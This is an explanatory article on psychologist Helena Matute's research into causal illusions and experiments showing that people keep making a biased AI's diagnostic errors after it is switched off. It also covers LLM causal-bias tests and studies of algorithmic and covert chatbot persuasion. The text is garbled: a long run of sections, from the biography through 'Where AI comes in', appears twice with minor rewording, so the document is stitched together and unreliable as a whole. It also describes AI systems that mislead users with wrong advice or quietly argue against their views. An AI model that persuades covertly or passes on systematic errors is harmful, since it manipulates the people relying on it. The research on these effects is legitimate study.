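# Helena Matute on how people absorb AI's errors, and her support for a pause in AI development

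## Who is Helena Matute, and what are causal illusions?

Helena Matute is professor of experimental psychology at the University of Deusto in Bilbao, Spain, where she directs the Experimental Psychology Laboratory (Labpsico). She studies how people learn what causes what, and why they so often believe that one thing causes another when it doesn't. In recent years she has also run experiments on how artificial intelligence influences human decisions. In the best known, published in 2023, she and Lucía Vicente found that people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after it was switched off. The same year she supported an open letter from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, which asked AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months.

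Matute's work on false causes long predates her work on AI. Her publication list at the Universidad de Deusto includes a 1993 article on whether people who face events they cannot control become helpless or superstitious, and a 1996 paper in *Psychological Science* on the illusion of control, the belief that one's own actions govern an outcome they do not affect. She later took up pseudoscience, and in 2019 she published a popular book on cognitive biases, *Nuestra mente nos engaña* ("Our mind deceives us"). According to the Universidad Complutense de Madrid's lecture notice *Influencia de la IA en las decisiones humanas* (2024), by September 2024 she had served as president of the Spanish Society of Experimental Psychology and sat on the scientific council of FECYT, Spain's public foundation for science and technology. She was also a full member of Jakiunde, the Basque academy of sciences,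 arts and letters. An undated biographical note from the Universidad de Burgos also lists visiting posts in Minnesota, Ghent, Sydney and Queensland.

Matute first worked on AI in 1991 and 1992, when she and E. Alberdi wrote conference papers and a book chapter on how a program might learn concepts from examples. They drew on psychological theories of association, and one paper simulated data from pigeons. Her interest in how machines affect people shows in the subtitle of her 2012 book with Miguel Vadillo, which runs from internet addiction to living with robots. She began to study this experimentally in 2021, when she and Ujué Agudo published tests of whether algorithms sway political and dating choices. The Basque research portal research.science.eus lists AI papers by her in every year from 2021 to 2024, alongside a steady run of papers on causal illusions.

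### The drug that does nothing

A causal illusion is the belief that one event causes another when the two are unrelated. Someone takes a pill, happens to feel better, and concludes that the pill worked. In *Illusions of causality*, Matute, Blanco and colleagues (2015) reviewed twenty years of their group's experiments on such beliefs. They wrote that causal illusions, like optical illusions, can happen to anyone, regardless of intelligence or personality, under conditions that psychologists know fairly well.

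The standard laboratory task resembles a small clinical trial. A participant imagines being a doctor and reads the records of fictitious patients on a screen, one at a time, usually 40 or 50 of them. Each record shows whether the patient took a drug and whether the patient then recovered. At the end, the participant rates how well the drug works, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (totally effective). Researchers label the four possible kinds of patient *a* (drug, recovery), *b* (drug, no recovery), *c* (no drug, recovery) and *d* (no drug, no recovery). They use the number of each kind to calculate the contingency, written ΔP, which is the probability of recovery with the drug minus the probability of recovery without it.

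ΔP = P(recovery | drug) − P(recovery | no drug) = a/(a + b) − c/(c + d)

A positive value suggests that the drug helps, a negative one that it hinders recovery. Zero means that it makes no difference, provided that the treated and untreated patients are otherwise alike. Take 100 patients, 80 of whom received the drug:

| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Took the drug | 64 | 16 |
| Did not take the drug | 16 | 4 |

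The recovery rate was 0.8 for both treated patients (64 of 80) and untreated patients (16 of 20), so ΔP is 0 and the right rating is at or near zero. Yet Moreno-Fernández, Blanco and Matute (2023) explain in *Recent advances in the study of the illusion of causality* that people usually believe the medicine is working when recovery rates are like these.

They lean that way because both recovery and use of the drug are common. When drug and recovery are independent, the share of patients in cell *a* is the product of the two rates, which here is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 in every hundred. If only a fifth of patients took the drug and only a fifth recovered, cell *a* would hold 4 in every hundred. The contingency is zero in both cases, but participants see many more apparent successes in the first, and people give these coincidences more weight than the other three kinds of case. Experiments have repeatedly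 found that the illusion grows when either the outcome or the supposed cause is frequent, and that it is strongest when both are.

Outside the laboratory, the two conditions tend to occur together. Back pain, for example, often goes away by itself, and a harmless remedy can be taken every few hours. Matute and colleagues call the result a vicious circle, in which people use a treatment often because it seems to work, and it seems to work because they use it often. They report an experiment by Blanco, Barberia and Matute (2014) that demonstrated this effect. Participants decided which patients should get a useless drug, which always produced side effects for one group of participants and never did for the other. The group without side effects gave the drug more often, saw fewer outcomes in untreated patients, and believed more strongly that the drug worked.

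Why coincidences weigh so heavily remains unsettled. In one family of theories, people do something like the ΔP sum but overweight cell *a*. In another, built on the 1972 Rescorla–Wagner model of learning, each case strengthens or weakens a mental link between cause and outcome, in proportion to how surprising the outcome was. Under the second account, the illusion should fade as cases accumulate. Moreno-Fernández and colleagues point out that a very long training procedure in 2019 showed no such fading, and they judge neither family clearly better. Prior beliefs also affect the illusion, which neither account was designed to explain. In a 2018 study, participants saw identical data on a political party's measures and the state of the economy, and the illusion was stronger when the party that seemed to deserve credit was on their own side.

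A causal illusion can also interfere with later learning. Yarritu, Matute and Luque (2015) varied how many patients took a useless drug A, which led one group of participants to believe in it firmly and another only weakly. Both groups then saw patients who took A together with a new drug B and recovered more often than untreated patients. The firm believers in A rated B lower than the weak believers did, apparently because they already credited A with the recoveries. Someone who takes a sham remedy "just in case" alongside a real one may therefore underestimate the real one.

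### Teaching people to resist it

If causal illusions come from never looking at the untreated patients, a lesson on why those patients matter should help. In *Implementation and Assessment of an Intervention to Debias Adolescents against Causal Illusions*, Barberia, Blanco and colleagues (2013) tried such a lesson with 60 secondary school students, around 14 years old on average, at a summer camp on technology and robotics.

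The experimenters began the session by strapping a small piece of ordinary ferrite to each student's wrist and claiming, with plenty of jargon, that it was a new material that sharpened mind and body. The students solved mazes only while wearing it, so they couldn't compare how they did without it. Then they did strength and balance exercises, always without the ferrite first, so that any benefit from warming up would seem to come from the ferrite. Next, they had a lesson on comparing what happens with and without a supposed cause while keeping everything else equal. The experimenters waited until the students had discussed what was wrong with the earlier tests before admitting that the ferrite did nothing. The session took about 80 minutes.

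Half the students did the drug task before all this and half afterwards. Each student judged two invented medicines, with 40 patients for each, and decided whether to treat each patient. With the useless medicine, six in eight patients recovered whether or not they were treated. With the effective one, six in eight recovered if treated and one in eight if not.

| | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
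|---|---|---|
| Mean rating of the useless medicine | 61.69 | 30.55 |
| Mean rating of the effective medicine | 70.28 | 71.81 |
| Share of patients given the useless medicine | 0.75 | 0.56 |

The middle row makes the experiment convincing because it shows that the students still credited the medicine that worked, even though having just been fooled by adults might well have made them distrust everything. They improved partly because they gave the useless medicine less often and so saw more untreated patients. A statistical analysis suggests that they also got better at interpreting the evidence they saw.

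Still, 30 is not zero, and the test came minutes after a lesson that used a herbal remedy as one of its examples, which is about as close to the drug task as a lesson can get. Moreno-Fernández and colleagues, writing ten years later, named long-term effects and transfer to other settings as the missing part of this research. (A larger study in high schools, with a six-month follow-up, appeared in 2024.)

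### Where AI comes in

The 2023 review does not discuss AI. The 2015 review mentions it once, in a remark about machines that learn rather than people who use them. Matute and colleagues ran the Rescorla–Wagner model as a computer program on data with zero contingency. Like people, the program at first linked cause and outcome, and the link lasted longest when both were frequent. With enough cases, the link disappeared.

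Ten years later, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) adapted the drug task for language models in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, drawing their instructions from a 2021 study by Matute's group. They wrote 1,000 lists of 20 to 100 patients, each list with a ΔP of zero, and asked three models to rate the treatment from 0 to 100. GPT-4o-Mini averaged about 76, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 41 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 33. The models received all the cases at once and needed only to count. Invented drug names did not lower the ratings, so knowledge of real medicines cannot be the whole explanation.

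I would not read those averages as a measure of how deluded the models were, or set them beside the students' 61.69.

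## Who is Helena Matute, and what are causal illusions?

Helena Matute is professor of experimental psychology at the University of Deusto in Bilbao, Spain, where she directs the Experimental Psychology Laboratory (Labpsico). She studies how people learn what causes what, and why they so often believe that something has an effect when it doesn't. She has also run experiments on how artificial intelligence influences human decisions. In the best known, from 2023, she and Lucía Vicente found that people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after they stopped using it. That year she also supported an open letter from the non-profit Future of Life Institute asking AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months.

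Matute's research on false causes is much older than her research on AI. Her publication list at the Universidad de Deusto includes a 1993 article on whether people who face events they cannot control become helpless or superstitious, and a 1996 paper in *Psychological Science* on the illusion of control, the belief that one's actions control an outcome they do not affect. She later took up pseudoscience, and in 2019 she published a book for general readers, *Nuestra mente nos engaña* ("Our mind deceives us"). By September 2024, according to the Universidad Complutense de Madrid lecture notice *Influencia de la IA en las decisiones humanas* (2024), she had served as president of the Spanish Society of Experimental Psychology and on the scientific council of FECYT, the Spanish Foundation for Science and Technology, and was a full member of Jakiunde, the Basque academy of sciences, arts and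 letters. An undated biographical note from the Universidad de Burgos also lists visiting posts in Minnesota, Ghent, Sydney and Queensland.

Matute has worked on AI in two periods. In 1991 and 1992 she and E. Alberdi used psychological theories of association to study how a program might learn concepts from examples; one of their papers simulated data from pigeons. Her later interest in how people live with machines appears in a 2012 book with Miguel Vadillo, whose subtitle runs from internet addiction to living with robots. She turned to experiments on the subject in 2021, when she and Ujué Agudo published tests of whether algorithms influence political and dating choices. The Basque research portal research.science.eus lists AI papers by her in every year from 2021 to 2024, alongside steady work on causal illusions.

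### The drug that does nothing

A causal illusion is the belief that one event causes another when they are unrelated. For example, someone takes a pill, happens to feel better, and concludes that the pill worked. In *Illusions of causality*, Matute, Blanco and colleagues (2015) reviewed twenty years of their group's experiments on such beliefs. They compared these beliefs to optical illusions because anyone can have them, under conditions that psychologists know fairly well, regardless of intelligence or personality.

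In the standard laboratory task, a participant imagines being a doctor and reads the records of fictitious patients on a screen, one at a time, usually 40 or 50 in all. Each patient either took a drug or did not, and then either recovered or did not. At the end, the participant rates how well the drug works, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (totally effective). Researchers label the four possible kinds of patient *a* (drug, recovery), *b* (drug, no recovery), *c* (no drug, recovery) and *d* (no drug, no recovery). They use the number of each kind to calculate the contingency, written ΔP, which is the probability of recovery with the drug minus the probability of recovery without it.

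ΔP = P(recovery | drug) − P(recovery | no drug) = a/(a + b) − c/(c + d)

A positive value suggests that the drug helps, a negative one that it hinders recovery. Zero means that it makes no difference, provided that the treated and untreated patients are otherwise alike. Take 100 patients, 80 of whom received the drug:

| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Took the drug | 64 | 16 |
| Did not take the drug | 16 | 4 |

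Of the 80 treated patients, 64 recovered, and of the 20 untreated patients, 16 recovered. Both rates are 0.8, so ΔP is 0 and the right rating is at or near zero. Yet Moreno-Fernández, Blanco and Matute (2023) explain in *Recent advances in the study of the illusion of causality* that people usually believe the medicine is working when they see recovery rates like these.

They lean that way because most patients in the table took the drug and most recovered. When drug and recovery are independent, the share of patients in cell *a* is the product of the two rates, here 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 in every hundred. If only a fifth of patients took the drug and only a fifth recovered, cell *a* would hold only 4 in every hundred. The contingency is zero in both cases, but in the first a participant sees many apparent successes, and people tend to give these coincidences more weight than the other kinds of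 case. Experiments have repeatedly found that the illusion grows when either the outcome or the supposed cause is frequent, and that it is strongest when both are.

Outside the laboratory, the two conditions often occur together. Back pain, for example, tends to go away by itself, and people can take a harmless remedy every few hours. Matute and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which frequent use makes a treatment seem to work, which leads people to keep using it often. They cite an experiment by Blanco, Barberia and Matute (2014) in which participants decided which patients should get a useless drug. The drug always caused side effects in the patients seen by one group of participants, and never in those seen by the other. The group that saw no side effects gave the drug more often, saw less of what happened to untreated patients, and believed more strongly that the drug worked.

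Why coincidences weigh so heavily remains unsettled. One group of theories holds that people calculate something like ΔP but give too much weight to cell *a*. Another, which includes the 1972 Rescorla–Wagner model of learning, holds that each case strengthens or weakens a mental link between cause and outcome, in proportion to how surprising the outcome was. The Rescorla–Wagner model predicts that the illusion should fade as cases accumulate. Moreno-Fernández and colleagues point out that a 2019 study with very long training found no such fading, and they judge neither group of theories clearly better. Both also need additions to account for the effect of prior beliefs. In a 2018 study, participants saw identical data on a political party's measures and the state of the economy, and the illusion was stronger when the conclusion suited their own politics.

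A causal illusion can also interfere with later learning. In another experiment, the group varied how many patients took a useless drug, A, so that one set of participants came to believe in it firmly and another only weakly. Everyone then saw patients who took A together with a new drug, B, and recovered more often than untreated patients. The firm believers in A rated B lower than the weak believers did, apparently because they credited A with some of the recoveries. People who take a sham remedy "just in case" alongside a real one may therefore underestimate the real one.

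### Teaching people to resist it

If much of the problem comes from overlooking the untreated patients, a lesson on why they matter should help. In *Implementation and Assessment of an Intervention to Debias Adolescents against Causal Illusions*, Barberia, Blanco and colleagues (2013) tried such a lesson with 60 secondary school students, whose average age was between 14 and 15, at a technology and robotics summer camp.

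The experimenters began the session by attaching a small piece of ordinary ferrite to each student's wrist and claiming, with plenty of jargon, that it was a new material that sharpened mind and body. The students solved mazes while wearing it, with no comparison to how they did without it. Then they did exercises of strength and balance, always first without the ferrite and then with it, so that any benefit from warming up would seem to come from the ferrite. The students then had a lesson on comparing what happens with and without a supposed cause, and on keeping everything else equal. The experimenters admitted that the ferrite did nothing only after the students had discussed what was wrong with the earlier tests. The session took about 80 minutes.

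About half the students did the drug task before all this, and the rest did it afterwards. Each student judged two invented medicines, seeing 40 patients for each medicine and choosing whether to treat each patient. Six in eight patients recovered with or without the useless medicine. For the effective one, six in eight treated patients recovered, compared with one in eight untreated patients.

| | Students tested before the lesson | Students tested after it |
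|---|---|---|
| Mean rating of the useless medicine | 61.69 | 30.55 |
| Mean rating of the effective medicine | 70.28 | 71.81 |
| Share of patients who got the useless medicine | 0.75 | 0.56 |

The middle row makes the experiment convincing because it shows that the students still credited the medicine that worked. Adults had just fooled them, so they might have distrusted everything. They improved partly because they gave the useless medicine less often and so saw more untreated patients. The rest of the improvement seems to come from interpreting the evidence better.

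Still, 30 is not zero, and the test came straight after a lesson that used a herbal remedy as one of its examples, which is about as close to the drug task as a lesson can get. Ten years later Moreno-Fernández and colleagues named long-term effects and transfer to other settings as the missing part of this research. (A larger study in high schools, with a six-month follow-up, appeared in 2024.)

### Where AI comes in

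The 2023 review does not discuss AI. The 2015 review mentions it once, in a remark about machines that learn rather than the people who use them. Matute and colleagues ran the Rescorla–Wagner model as a computer program on data with zero contingency. Like people, the program linked cause and outcome for a while, most persistently when both were frequent. The link disappeared after enough cases.

In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) adapted the drug task for language models, with instructions based on a 2021 study by Matute's group. They generated 1,000 lists of 20 to 100 patients, each with a ΔP of zero, and asked three models to rate the treatment. GPT-4o-Mini averaged about 76 out of 100, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 41 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 33. The models received all the cases in a list at once and only needed to count them. Invented drug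 names did not lower the ratings, so knowledge of real medicines cannot be the whole explanation.

Those averages don't reliably show how strong the illusion was. Carro and colleagues tested no people for comparison, and they concede that models may simply avoid the ends of a scale, so a noncommittal 50 could look like a belief in the drug. The three models are also several generations old, and newer ones have been tested only on related tasks. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) described two communities with the same proportion of good and bad behaviour, one in 26 statements and the other in 13, and asked people and GPT-5.2 to choose a teammate from one of them. People picked the community with fewer statements 46% of the time, while GPT-5.2 did so only 12% of the time. When the task involved companies and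 investments, GPT-5.2 was about as balanced as people were. It is also debatable whether preferring the better documented option is a mistake.

Prior belief also influences newer models, much as it influenced the voters of 2018. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), AI agents analysed medical data that contained no real effect. Claude Opus 4.8 never reported harm when the supposed cause was a vaccine, but did so in 24% of runs when it was alcohol. However, in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder compared more than 20 models with people on a different set of causal problems and found that most of the models reasoned in a more rule-like way than people did. Whether a language model shares the human weakness therefore seems to depend a good deal on the task.

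Matute herself asks what happens to the people who use AI. In the abstract of her 2024 Madrid lecture, she put the workings of the human mind first, as the basis for understanding how AI influences decisions, but she did not mention causal illusions. Her research on them can still be applied to AI. A doctor who consults an AI on nearly every case, in a clinic where most patients do well anyway, is like the participant with 64 coincidences in a hundred, and has few cases without the AI for comparison. Judging by the drug experiments, the doctor would trust the AI too much. But this is an inference, and it has a gap, because a good AI does improve results, so its contingency is above zero and it deserves some credit.

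The documented link between Matute's research on causal illusions and her AI experiments is a shared set of images. In a 2020 study, Blanco, Moreno-Fernández and Matute replaced the plain report of recovery with pictures of fictitious human tissue. Participants had to classify each picture as diseased or not from its mix of dark and light cells. An 80-to-20 split was easy to classify, and a 60-to-40 split was hard. Participants who more often read the ambiguous pictures as the outcome they were looking for formed stronger causal illusions. Vicente and Matute later used these images in their AI experiments and added a simulated assistant that suggested the answer.

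## Do people keep making an AI's errors after it is switched off?

In the laboratory, some people do, at least for the next few minutes. Vicente and Matute call this the inheritance of AI bias in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), where "bias" means a systematic error and need not involve prejudice. It differs from automation bias, in which people too readily accept an automated system's wrong advice while the system is still giving it.

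### Dark cells and light cells

Vicente and Matute reused the tissue images from the 2020 study of causal illusions, each a square of 2,500 dots that stood for cells. The patient had Lindsay syndrome, an invented disease, if most cells were dark, and was healthy if most were light. For half of the participants, the colours meant the opposite. Participants practised on 12 images and had to get at least five of the last six right before going on.

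Participants then classified 60 images, ten for each of six mixtures of dark and light cells, ranging from 80% dark to 20% dark. In the AI group, each image came with a label reading "positive" or "negative", supposedly from a diagnostic AI. In fact, the researchers had set the labels themselves, making them right on 50 images and wrong on the ten critical samples, in which 40% of the cells were dark and 60% light. By the rule participants had just learned, these patients were healthy, but the label read "positive". None of the first ten images was a critical sample, so participants could come to trust the labels before seeing a wrong one.

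Although the critical samples were among the harder mixtures, people working alone got only 5% to 7% of them wrong.

### Three experiments

Experiment 1 tested only whether people would follow the bad advice. Among 169 psychology students, those with the AI misclassified 2.21 of the ten critical samples on average, and those without it 0.69. (The paper's table of error rates gives slightly lower values, equivalent to 1.9 and 0.6.)

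In Experiment 2, 199 people from an online recruitment site did the same task, and then both groups classified 25 more images without AI. While the AI was on, the error rate on critical samples was 0.35 in the AI group and 0.06 in the comparison group. Once it was off, the rates were 0.18 and 0.05. The AI group's error rate roughly halved but was still more than three times the comparison group's.

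The second phase also included five images with as many dark cells as light ones. The rule didn't cover these, and the AI had never suggested an answer for them. If people had carried the AI's error over to these images, they should have tended to answer "positive", as the AI had for the critical samples. Those who had worked with the AI classified an average of 2.91 of the five as "positive", compared with 2.15 for those who hadn't. Guessing would give 2.5, so part of the difference comes from the comparison group choosing "positive" less often than chance.

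The 197 people in Experiment 3 each did one phase with the AI and one without it, in either order. Each phase had 40 images, ten of them critical. Vicente and Matute expected people who worked alone first to resist the AI better, but those people's error rate rose from 0.07 alone to 0.37 with the AI. People who started with the AI had an error rate of 0.37 with it and 0.33 without it, although they were told on screen that it was now off. They also called 3.72 of the five evenly mixed images "positive" on average, compared with 2.65 for people who had not yet used the AI.

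In Experiment 2, 58% of the AI group reported noticing the AI's errors, and in Experiment 3, 80.7% of participants did. The difference may be partly because the AI was wrong on a quarter of its images in Experiment 3 and a sixth in Experiment 2. Perhaps participants noticed a few wrong labels without working out that all the errors were on one mixture.

Participants also differed widely, which the averages don't show. In Experiment 2, after the AI was switched off, the mean error rate was 0.18, with a standard deviation of 0.31. That standard deviation is nearly twice what one would expect if every participant had the same 18% chance of getting each critical sample wrong. Some people probably adopted the AI's answer almost completely, while many others didn't adopt it at all.

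### Careless looking or a new rule?

Vicente and Matute offer two explanations. People may have stopped looking closely while the AI was doing the work, and then needed time to start again. Or they may have learned a new rule from the AI's answers, something like "positive if at least 40% of the cells are dark".

They lean towards the new-rule explanation. In Experiment 3 they found no significant fall in errors after the AI was switched off. If people had only been slow to refocus, their errors should also have faded over the following images, but they did not. Careless looking also does not easily explain why the error spread to the evenly mixed images.

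Their table of error rates gives another reason, which I find more convincing than the lack of a fall in errors. Careless people should also misjudge samples with 60% dark cells and 40% light, the reverse of the critical samples, because they are just as close to even. Yet people who had used the AI got only 1% or 2% of those wrong after it was switched off. Nearly all of their errors were in the same direction as the AI's. In Experiment 3 they even called 5% of the images with only 30% dark cells "positive", although the AI had classified those correctly. People who had not used the AI almost never made that mistake.

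People may have picked up a habit of answering "positive" when unsure, rather than a rule about colours. In Experiment 2, the AI labelled 40 of the 60 images "positive", when only 30 were.

The lack of a significant fall in errors in Experiment 3 is weaker evidence. The p-value was .085, above the usual threshold of .05, but that doesn't show that errors stayed level. The difference would easily have been significant if the researchers hadn't corrected for comparing many pairs of results at once, though the correction was a reasonable precaution. In Experiment 2, errors clearly did fall. So it seems that some errors came from obeying the advice and stopped when it did, while people had learned to make the rest.

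### How long, and in whom?

Vicente and Matute write that biased recommendations can influence behaviour "in the long term", but their 2023 experiments did not measure long-term effects. Participants completed the phases with and without the AI in the same session, and nobody returned the next day. The sessions were short. Vicente and Matute (2026) report in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* that a later version with as many images as Experiment 2 took about 14 minutes.

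The findings on trust need similar care. In Experiments 1 and 2, participants who made more errors on critical samples also rated the AI as more helpful and more accurate, with correlations between 0.54 and 0.64. They trusted AI in healthcare more, too. But the researchers asked about trust only after the task, so following the AI may have produced the high ratings, rather than trust making people easier to mislead. Someone who had agreed with the AI on every image had little reason to call it inaccurate. In Experiment 3, the correlations were close to zero.

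The study also differed from real medical practice. In Scientific American's *Humans Absorb Bias from AI*, Joseph Kvedar, a professor of dermatology at Harvard Medical School, called the design "almost flawless" as psychology but saw very limited implications for physicians, because the study involved neither trained professionals nor approved software. Keith Dreyer of the American College of Radiology's Data Science Institute said that the premise "is not consistent with medical imaging". Psychologists were more impressed. Lisa Fazio of Vanderbilt University considered the finding that people repeat an AI's bias after they stop using it truly new. Celeste Kidd of the University of California, Berkeley, speculated about a case outside medicine, suggesting that police officials in Santa Cruz, California, may have absorbed the bias of the crime-prediction software that the city banned in 2020.

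I think the doctors have a point. A participant who learned the majority rule five minutes ago has little experience to back it up, whereas a radiologist has years of cases. But real scans are more ambiguous than coloured dots, and people relied on the AI's pattern even when the dots gave no answer.

### Medical students

The next study, *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning* (Vicente, Matute and colleagues, 2025), gave the same task to 86 first- and third-year medical students, whose average age was just under 20. Half of the students classified 60 images with the AI and half without it, and then everyone classified 25 more without it. Nobody received feedback on their answers in either phase.

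Medical students kept making the AI's errors after it was switched off, although the researchers had thought they might take more care over a task that resembled their future work. With the AI on, the students' error rate on critical samples was 0.35, compared with 0.01 for those working alone. Once it was off, the rates were 0.26 and 0.01. Students who had used the AI put 76% of the evenly mixed images in the category that its error favoured, compared with 39% for the others. However, the students were beginners, and counting coloured cells takes no medical knowledge.

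On the images where the AI had been right, its former users did slightly better than the other students, with error rates of about 0.00 and 0.02. Vicente and colleagues take this as a sign that an AI can also pass on good habits. In *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) point out that a single change could explain both the benefit and the harm. The students may have become more willing to say "positive" without getting better at telling the images apart. If people normally draw the line between healthy and diseased at 50% dark cells, and the AI taught them to draw it at, say, 35%, they would misjudge the critical samples and call the evenly mixed images "positive". They would also find images with 60% dark cells easier than before, because those would now be further from the line.

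Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues also object to the statistics. The 2025 analysis treated every answer as independent, but the answers came from 86 people, and one person's answers tend to resemble each other. This makes the results look more certain than they are. The 25-percentage-point gap on critical samples would probably still be statistically significant under a stricter test, but I am less sure about the two-point gap.

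Vicente and Matute found the effect again in 2026, in a group that received no warning about AI errors.

| Error rate on critical samples | AI on | After the AI went off | Comparison group without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicente and Matute, 2023, Experiment 2 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Vicente and Matute, 2023, Experiment 3 (AI first) | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Vicente and colleagues, 2025 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
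| Vicente and Matute, 2026, no warning | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

The figures with the AI on are very similar across the four rows, but the figures after it is switched off vary more. After subtracting the errors that people make anyway, between 45% and 87% of the extra errors continued once the AI was off. All four rows come from overlapping teams using nearly the same task, so they show that the effect is repeatable but provide little evidence about other kinds of work.

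Cabitza and Vicente have also looked at whether people can learn something useful in this way. As Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues recount, 289 medical students took part in a simulated diagnostic task in which some cases depended on a criterion that nobody had told them about. When students later worked on those cases without the AI, those who had earlier been told after each answer whether they and the AI were right scored 56%, while those who had received only the AI's advice scored 48%. The difference suggests learning, but a greater readiness to answer "positive" would also have raised the score, because that was the right answer to all of these cases.

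### Faces, dots and financial managers

The best independent evidence comes from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), by Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot at University College London, which reports experiments with 1,401 people in total. In two of the main tasks, participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, so they couldn't copy it on that item. But the AI stayed on throughout, so these tasks show whether people's own judgement drifts while they work alongside an AI, which is not quite the same as what happens after it is switched off.

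In one task, people saw 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the group looked more sad or more happy. The right answer was "sad" half the time, and the first 50 participants chose it 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers output "sad" 65% of the time. New participants then worked with this network. Their first answers were "sad" 49.9% of the time before they worked with it and 61.4% of the time by the last block of trials.

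Glickman and Sharot also tested whether it matters that the adviser is an AI, which the tissue experiments leave open. Participants who saw other people's answers instead of the network's did not drift, but those answers were also less biased. When the researchers passed the network's answers off as a person's, participants drifted only to 55.3%. So the network's stronger bias and the label "AI" both seem to have contributed to the drift.

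In the second task, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. One algorithm overstated the figure by 25 points on average. People's own estimates rose by only about two points, and in a follow-up with longer exposure their bias reached about five points. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. The two algorithms influenced people equally, but participants believed the accurate one had influenced them more.

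The third task comes closest to switching the AI off. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, looked at pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, and then chose again. White men made up 85% of the generated pictures. Participants picked a White man 32% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38% afterwards, while a group that saw abstract patterns instead went from 28% to 27%. The question has no strictly correct answer, and the second test again came right after the pictures. Glickman and Sharot leave open how long any of these effects last.

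*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) reports a similar drift in people making medical judgements involving influenza and dengue. With a biased AI, their estimates for dengue kept rising, even those they gave before seeing its advice. With a balanced AI, the estimates fell.

### Clinicians and forecasters

Most studies of clinicians test them only while the AI is on. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee doctors chose the wrong care to match a mistaken AI estimate in 19.4% of the cases where they had categorised the breast image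 correctly. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, found that misleading AI explanations made 111 medical students less accurate, while correct ones brought no significant benefit. Expertise evidently doesn't stop people from following bad advice, but these studies did not test whether experts go on to repeat the errors without the AI.

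Two other studies come closer. Kwong and colleagues described a group of clinicians whose decisions changed after they repeatedly saw an AI's predictions, apparently because they had guessed the criteria it used. This was a case study, so other causes are hard to rule out. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported that doctors who had routinely used AI during colonoscopies found fewer adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, when they worked without it.

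The colonoscopy result, though, is a general decline in performance, not a copied error, and so is the main result of *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026). In one of its experiments, on reading tasks, people who had lost their AI helper solved 76% of the test problems, while people who had never had one solved 89%. Those who had lost the helper also skipped more problems, which suggests that they were trying less hard. In the tissue experiments, by contrast, people made one specific error and did no worse elsewhere.

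Evidence from forecasting, however, weakly suggests that people don't absorb AI's errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the biases of language models with those of human forecasters across different categories of question. Before ChatGPT came out, the two were closely correlated (0.87), presumably because the models had learned from what people wrote. If forecasters had since been absorbing the models' errors, the correlation should have held or risen. Instead it fell to −0.28. The mix of questions may have changed between the two periods, which weakens this evidence, but it comes from real forecasts made over years rather than a 15-minute experiment with coloured dots.

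## Can human oversight or warnings protect people from an AI's influence?

The evidence so far suggests that human oversight and warnings partly protect people from an AI's influence. Matute's group has tested two ways to keep people from adopting an AI's errors: having someone check its output, and warning that person that it may be wrong. Checking protected people less than the researchers had hoped. Warnings cut errors in two experiments but had little immediate effect in a third.

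### Faces with a badge

Before testing any remedy, Agudo and Matute (2021) examined whether an algorithm could influence people at all in *The influence of algorithms on political and dating decisions*. Participants took a fake personality test and all received the same flattering analysis, which most found fairly accurate. The supposed algorithm then showed them eight photographs of strangers. They rated from 1 to 9 how willing they were to vote for each person, or to message them on a dating site.

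For an open recommendation, four of the faces carried a badge reading "+90% compatibility". For a covert one, the researchers used no badge and instead showed participants the four faces four or five times earlier in the session, because people tend to like what is familiar. The table gives the gap between recommended and other faces, in standard deviations.

| Experiment | Participants | Open | Covert |
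|---|---|---|---|
| 1, politics | 441 | 0.56 | – |
| 2, politics | 218 | – | 0.11 (not significant) |
| 3, dating | 280 | 0.24 (not significant) | 0.24 |
| 4, politics | 202 | 0.49 | 0.26 (not significant) |
| 4, dating | 198 | 0.21 (not significant) | 0.41 |

Agudo and Matute conclude that open persuasion works better in politics and covert persuasion in dating. Experiment 4 supports this conclusion, but Experiment 3 hardly does, since the badge and the repetition had equally large effects and only one of those effects was statistically significant.

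They also suspected that companies able to experiment on millions of users could persuade people far more strongly. A longer study suggests otherwise for covert political persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 after a single openly persuasive conversation. Open persuasion beat covert persuasion in politics in both studies, although their covert methods were very different, with a hidden argument in this one and a familiar face in the other.

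### Confirm or modify

Catalonia's prison service uses RisCanvi to predict whether inmates will reoffend. It is a human-in-the-loop system, in which an official must confirm or change the assessment before it takes effect. Automation bias may lead officials to confirm wrong assessments.

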